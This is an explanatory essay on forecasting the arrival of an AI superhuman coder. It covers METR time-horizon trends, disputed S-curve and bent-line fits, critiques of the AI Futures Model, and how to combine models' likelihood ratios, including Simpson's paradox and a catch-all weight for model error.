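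Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the horizon should be defined by a random task, but his Bayesian model gave horizons about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss's model included tasks whose human times were only estimates. The noise in those estimates makes difficulty look more variable than it is. Bayesian models of similar data can put the same system's 80% horizon at 5 minutes or at roughly 80 minutes, a difference of four doublings, or about 17 months at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. This difference affects a ratio between arrival dates if the forecaster takes the measured horizon from one model and the required horizon from another, but it doesn't affect a ratio between growth rates.

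### A forecast plateau

METR had considered an S-shaped curve and found that its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, was far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues got a different result largely because they minimised squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised it in the logarithm of the horizon. Without the logarithm, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-2, whose whole horizon was a few seconds, so the newest models determine almost the entire curve. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the two fits optimise different things and both are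 judged on the data they were fitted to.

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes two months after the inflection, so the ceiling can't be much above 4.6 hours. METR's new task suite raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 7.1 hours. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows that the analysis's forecast was already wrong for the first model released after it.

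That result counts against only one of the possible plateaus. Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for an AI's base abilities and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of several such curves can look exponential until the last one passes its inflection, and then level off. In this model, steady growth depends on new breakthroughs arriving in time to replace exhausted ones, and past data can't show whether the next one will arrive in time. Their fit put the reasoning curve's inflection at 6 June 2026, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that month were far too uncertain to test that prediction.

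For people who don't understand what drives a trend, Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's essay that it should last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted $T$ years, the chance that it ends within another $t$ is

$$P(\text{ends within }t)=\frac{t}{T+t}$$

He dates the trend from 2019, seven years before he was writing, which gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. But if the trend changed in spring 2024, the current one had lasted only two years when he wrote, and the same rule gives 50%. The forecaster's prior for a slowdown therefore depends on whether the trend changed in 2024.

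### The break in 2024

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone isn't evidence of a break. The fair comparison is a Bayes factor, which averages the likelihood over the slopes and break dates that each hypothesis allows. A common approximation takes the best-fitting likelihood and divides it by the square root of the number of data points, once for each extra parameter. A bend adds two parameters, its date and a second slope, so with 16 AI models as data points, the data must be more than 16 times as likely under the best-fitting bent line as under the best-fitting straight line before the comparison favours a bend.

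If it made them 100 times as likely, the ratio would be about 6. Someone who began with odds of 4:1 against a break would then give it a probability of 61%.

Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, added a bent line to Moss's analysis and modelled the errors in METR's human times. His fitted line bends in early 2024, with ability rising more than seven times as fast afterwards. The bent line received 64% of the weight in a combination chosen to give the best predictions, which he called "a lean, not a clear win". These weights show how useful each curve is in the combination and aren't posterior probabilities. The evidence in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is similarly mild, as joining the old readings to the new ones made the long-run fit slightly less linear.

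Comparing several measures gives stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to earlier data, from a straight line to one that diverges on a finite date, and measured their errors on later data. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

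The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single line fitted best. In this test, a system gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed reinforcement learning at this kind of task, whereas coding and mathematics problems are ideal for it because a program can check the answers. That fits the theory that scaled-up reinforcement learning caused the break, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a break there.

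The timing doesn't fit well with a simple version of this theory. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 on its own index and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. An informal reanalysis of METR's data refitted the bent trend line thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time, and half of the fits put the bend between February and May. Several models that didn't reason at length also lie on the faster trend. Developers may have been using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they released models that visibly reason, but outsiders can't tell when they started.

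Part of the break may come from METR's measuring scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's curve did. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about 4 minutes, so its successors needed relatively little improvement to reach 30 minutes. This could explain some of the rapid growth in 2024. It can't explain growth from 30 minutes to 12 hours, where difficulty does rise almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

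The cause of the break matters for forecasting the AC even if everybody agrees on the current doubling time. If reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost, or mostly improved skills that a program can grade, fast growth now is more compatible with a late AC. In the earlier example, the four-month trend had a probability of 0.8 if the AC arrives before 2030 and 0.4 if it arrives later. Raising the 0.4 to 0.6 for this reason would lower the ratio for a 16-hour horizon from 1.4 to about 1.2.

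### One setting in the AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, the AC's arrival date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Switching to steady exponential growth delayed Kokotajlo's AC date by five years, and Kwa got dates from 2028 to 2049 by varying this setting alone. A user who made the same switch with the website's default parameters got 2042. In his note for METR, Kwa argues that even rough measurements of uplift would give much narrower forecasts.

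The case for easier doublings rests partly on the idea that AI's horizon will eventually become infinite. A different picture of long tasks makes that look less natural. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, treats a task as a sequence of steps that all have to go well. In the simplest case, with the same success rate $p$ at each step, the number of steps an AI completes half the time is

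$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

At 99% success per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, and at 99.5% it is 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so the horizon can grow exponentially and still be finite, as long as some chance of an unrecoverable error remains. In this simplest case, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, which would explain why METR found that both grow at the same rate. But METR's figures for Opus 4.5 give a proportion of only about 17%, so real tasks don't follow the simplest case. Ududec fitted a more flexible version, which explained patterns across AI models that METR's curve did not, but left similar patterns across tasks unexplained.

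Much of titotal's critique of the model behind *AI 2027* concerns its accelerating version, in which the first doubling of AI's time horizon took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time. titotal points out that with those settings, a superhuman coder would arrive by 2029 even if AI started from a horizon of one nanosecond. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

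In another test, titotal ran the model backwards. It implied that research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Anyone can do this check before using a model for likelihood ratios, and a model that gets the past wrong shouldn't get much weight when it predicts a benchmark score.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a \$500 bounty. They agreed that a graph they had publicised didn't represent the model's typical runs. But they defended including effects for which they had little data, arguing that a forecast of this kind can't rely on measured trends alone, and they considered their model the least bad one available. Lifland had given accelerating growth a 45% probability. He thought the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would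 still be above 10% without such growth, assuming the rest of the model was right.

titotal was right that the data didn't single out this curve. That isn't a reason to give accelerating growth a probability of zero, though, and a forecaster can calculate the ratio with and without it. The earlier table combined four required horizons with two doubling times, and with steady growth it gave a ratio of 1.6 for a 16-hour reading. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, all four cases with the four-month trend arrive before 2030, as do two of the four with the seven-month trend. (A third misses by about a month.) The ratio for the same reading becomes 2.1.

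The ratio increases because the required horizon now matters much less. In the steady model, even knowing for certain that the trend was fast gave a ratio of only 3, because the required horizon was still uncertain. With shrinking doubling times, a fast trend always leads to an AC before 2030, so the ratio has no upper limit.

### Pooling several models

How should a forecaster combine these ratios? As with different noise levels, she should average the probabilities, not the ratios. Her weights also have to be conditional on the hypothesis:

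$$P(e\mid\text{short})=\sum_m P(e\mid\text{short},m)\,P(m\mid\text{short})$$

$$P(m\mid\text{short})=\frac{P(\text{short}\mid m)\,P(m)}{P(\text{short})}$$

The same formulas apply to the long hypothesis. Here $P(m)$ is her initial confidence in model $m$. A model that usually gives an early AC makes up a larger share of the short worlds than of the long ones.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Model A gives the short hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and the event a probability of 0.8, whether arrival is early or late. Model B gives 0.1 and 0.2. Within each model the event is irrelevant to the arrival date, so each has a ratio of exactly 1. If the forecaster trusts them equally, A accounts for 90% of the short worlds and 10% of the long ones, and

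$$\frac{0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}=\frac{0.74}{0.26}\approx2.8$$

Because the event is evidence for A over B, and A predicts early arrival, her confidence in A rises from 50% to 80% and her probability of early arrival from 50% to 74%. Using equal weights for both hypotheses would have given a ratio of 1 and missed the update.

The ratio gets smaller as she becomes more confident in either model. It is 1.6 if she initially gives model A a 90% probability, and 1.2 if she gives it 1%.

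Pooling models can even reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose the event is a high coding score. In Model A, coding is a hard skill that leads directly to the AC, so high scores are rare and early arrival has a probability of 0.9. In Model B, high scores come from training on checkable tasks, so they are common, but early arrival has a probability of only 0.1.

| Model | Early arrival | High score if early | High score if late | Ratio |
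|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Under each model, the score is evidence for early arrival, but when the models are combined it becomes evidence for late arrival, because it suggests that B, which predicts later arrival, is the better model. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It is a risk with benchmark scores if whatever makes them rise quickly also gives reason to doubt that they measure useful work.

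Pooling changes the ratio much less for the 16-hour reading. With equal confidence in steady and shrinking doubling times, six of the ten short cases and two of the six long ones come from the shrinking version. The pooled probabilities are 0.171 for the short cases and 0.102 for the long ones, a ratio of 1.7.

Weighting all published models equally would be a poor default, because many of them share assumptions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE and Davidson's model both took their compute thresholds from the method behind biological anchors. A forecaster who gave a quarter of her weight each to biological anchors, Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model would therefore place three quarters of it on that one method. She could instead divide her weight between methods first, then among the models that use each one.

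### Allowing for error in every model

Even a well-chosen set of models may omit a factor that turns out to matter. Kwa writes that any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. The models' agreement is little evidence about how likely a wall is, since few of them include one.

The simplest remedy is to add a catch-all, which represents the possibility that every model is wrong. Suppose the pooled models give an event a probability of 0.6 if the AC arrives early and 0.2 if it arrives late, a ratio of 3. The forecaster puts 30% of her weight on the catch-all and, having no idea what it implies, gives the event a probability of 0.4 in both cases. The ratio is then

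$$\frac{0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.4}{0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.4}=\frac{0.54}{0.26}\approx2.1$$

Even odds would move to 68% instead of 75%. The 0.4 is a guess, but it doesn't need to be very accurate. The ratio would be 2.6 with 0.1 and 1.7 with 0.8.

The catch-all matters far more when a model gives an extreme ratio. If the event has a probability of 0.6 with early arrival and 0.001 with late arrival, the models alone give a ratio of 600. Putting 30% on the catch-all reduces the ratio to 4.5, and even 5% reduces it to 28. If arrival is late, most of the event's probability then comes from the chance that the models are wrong, so refining their estimate of 0.001 is not worth the effort.

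This example uses the same 30% for early and late arrival, which assumes that unknown errors don't favour either. Lifland disagreed in December 2025, when he moved his median for the AC from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the previous model, from December 2028 to 2030, and thought it had improved the forecast. To reflect this view, a forecaster could put 20% on the catch-all in short worlds and 40% in long ones. The ratio would then be 2.0, so in this case the asymmetry affects her prior date much more than it affects the update.

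A surprising event should also increase the weight on the catch-all, the hypothesis that every model is wrong. AI Futures Project's most aggressive distribution gave a probability of under 4% to the speed-up that the forecasters inferred from METR's November report. If someone had put 10% on the catch-all and thought the speed-up had a 40% chance under it, the report would raise her weight on the catch-all to at least 53%. The February 2027 median for the superhuman AI researcher came from filtering the model's runs, so it would then apply to less than half of her probability.
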